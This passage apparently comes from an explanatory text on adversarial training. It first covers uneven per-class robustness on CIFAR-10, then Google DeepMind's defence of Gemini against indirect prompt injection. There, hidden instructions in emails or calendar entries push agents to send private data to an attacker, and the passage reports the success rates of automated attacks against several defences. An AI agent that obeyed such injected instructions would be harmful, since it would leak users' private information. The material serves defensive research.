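An average can also hide large differences between kinds of input. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and PGD training for each class in CIFAR-10. Every class has the same number of images, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the differences. The table shows the two classes with the highest errors after ordinary training and the two with the lowest. The last column applies the break-even formula to each class, using the ordinary network's 0% accuracy under attack.

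| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | Under attack, PGD training | Break-even attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 58% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 33% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 5% |

Clean accuracy fell more than five times as much for cats as for cars, while robustness rose only about a quarter as much. The network's overall break-even share is about 16%, which would be a poor guide for anyone who mainly needs to recognise cats. The paper's figures for cats vary slightly, with clean accuracy between 65.2% and 67.2% after PGD training, but this hardly affects the comparison. Xu and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser that does well overall but is inaccurate and easy to attack on a few signs.

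They explain the pattern with two classes, an easy one that is tightly packed and a hard one that is spread out. In a version with a single input number, suppose the easy class averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1, the hard class averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and both are equally common. The classifier assigns everything below a boundary to the easy class. A boundary at −0.34 makes the fewest errors on clean inputs.

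An attacker who can move each number by 1 brings the two classes closer together. Many inputs from the easy class now lie near the old boundary, so moving the boundary towards the hard class prevents more errors than it causes. A boundary at 0.24 gives the fewest errors under attack.

| Boundary and inputs | Errors, easy class | Errors, hard class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34, clean | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
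| 0.24, clean | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| −0.34, attacked | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| 0.24, attacked | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

Moving the boundary lowers the average error under attack by only 2.3 points, and the hard class does worse both with and without an attack. On CIFAR-10 the hard classes gained some robustness, so the effect there was milder than in this example. The example still shows that minimising average robust error can be enough to create a large gap between classes.

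Xu and colleagues reduced the gap by checking each class's errors during training. If a class did much worse than average, they gave its errors more weight, or trained on larger alterations of its images, up to twice the usual budget. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Under PGD, average | Under PGD, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
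| With extra weight | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| With extra weight and larger alterations | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Extra weight alone recovered 11.3 points of clean accuracy in the worst class and lowered the average by only half a point. On the house numbers in SVHN, the combined method also raised average clean accuracy, from 90.6% to 92.3%. At least some of the uneven loss therefore seems avoidable, but Xu and colleagues tested their method only against PGD, the kind of attack they had used in training.

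Researchers have kept working on the gap. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training (2022)* reports a significant improvement from balancing both the classes that attacked images come from and the classes they end up in, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness (2023)* still describes the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory.

### Gemini and hidden instructions

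*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is one of the more detailed accounts of adversarial training in a large language model. The researchers studied agents that read emails or calendar entries containing an attacker's hidden instructions. An attack succeeded if the agent sent private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The attacker had to write one message that worked across many conversations without knowing what they contained. Finding such a message for an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

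The researchers first tested eight defences that leave the model's weights unchanged. Four alter the prompt, and four try to detect attacks. They attacked each defence with three automated methods, TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search. For each method, a fixed attack reused messages generated against the undefended model, while an adaptive attack generated messages against the defended one. The adaptive attack did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and method. The fixed attack did better in the other eight, possibly because of an effect like gradient masking, so a tester needs to run both.

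For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind added adversarial fine-tuning, which means further training on attacks paired with safe responses. The developers generated thousands of successful attacks, produced responses that ignored the hidden instructions and still did what the user had asked, and trained the model on those. They also used reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool. These are the success rates of new attacks that the researchers optimised against each model:

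| Task | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Average attack success across the six rows fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, which still succeeded in 53.6% of email tests and 94.6% of calendar tests. Fine-tuning almost eliminated one kind of attack and barely affected another on a tool left out of the training.

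The new model looked much more robust on a fixed test than on the adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 on both models, and the success rate fell from 92% on the older model to 18% on the new one. They acknowledge that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways, including being more capable. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they suspect that this partly offset the benefit of the training.

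The evidence on ordinary capability is weaker. Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training need not noticeably harm a model's other abilities, citing the fine-tuned model's score of 1392 on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers. That score matched other leading models at the time. It shows that the finished model was good, but measuring any loss in ordinary capability would require comparing it with the same model without adversarial fine-tuning. A small loss, or a larger one on particular tasks, could easily go unnoticed in a single overall score.

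### Filters and warnings around a model

Unlike fine-tuning, placing a classifier around a language model leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model handles everything the classifier lets through as before. However, the classifier blocks some harmless material by mistake, and each check requires extra computation. Fine-tuning adds no computation per answer if the model stays the same size, but it can change any answer the model gives.

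One of the filters that Shi and colleagues tested blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. With the filter set to block 1% of harmless material, the best fixed attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. At that setting, an operator who checked one million harmless documents a day would block 10,000, ten times as many as at the 0.1% rate used for malware. Other defences use a language model to judge whether an attack has taken place. If that check used as much computing as the original answer, it would double the computing needed for each request.

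One of the most effective additions was a much simpler defense, a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information. With this warning, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.0 10.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% against the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 without it. Combining the warning with the fine-tuned model lowered the rate to 6.2%. At that rate, an attacker who sent the same message to 1,000 users would still succeed with about 62 of them, although the public version of Gemini has further protections that these tests left out. The warning could also stop the model from sharing information, such as a passport number that a travel agent needs, when the user wants it to.
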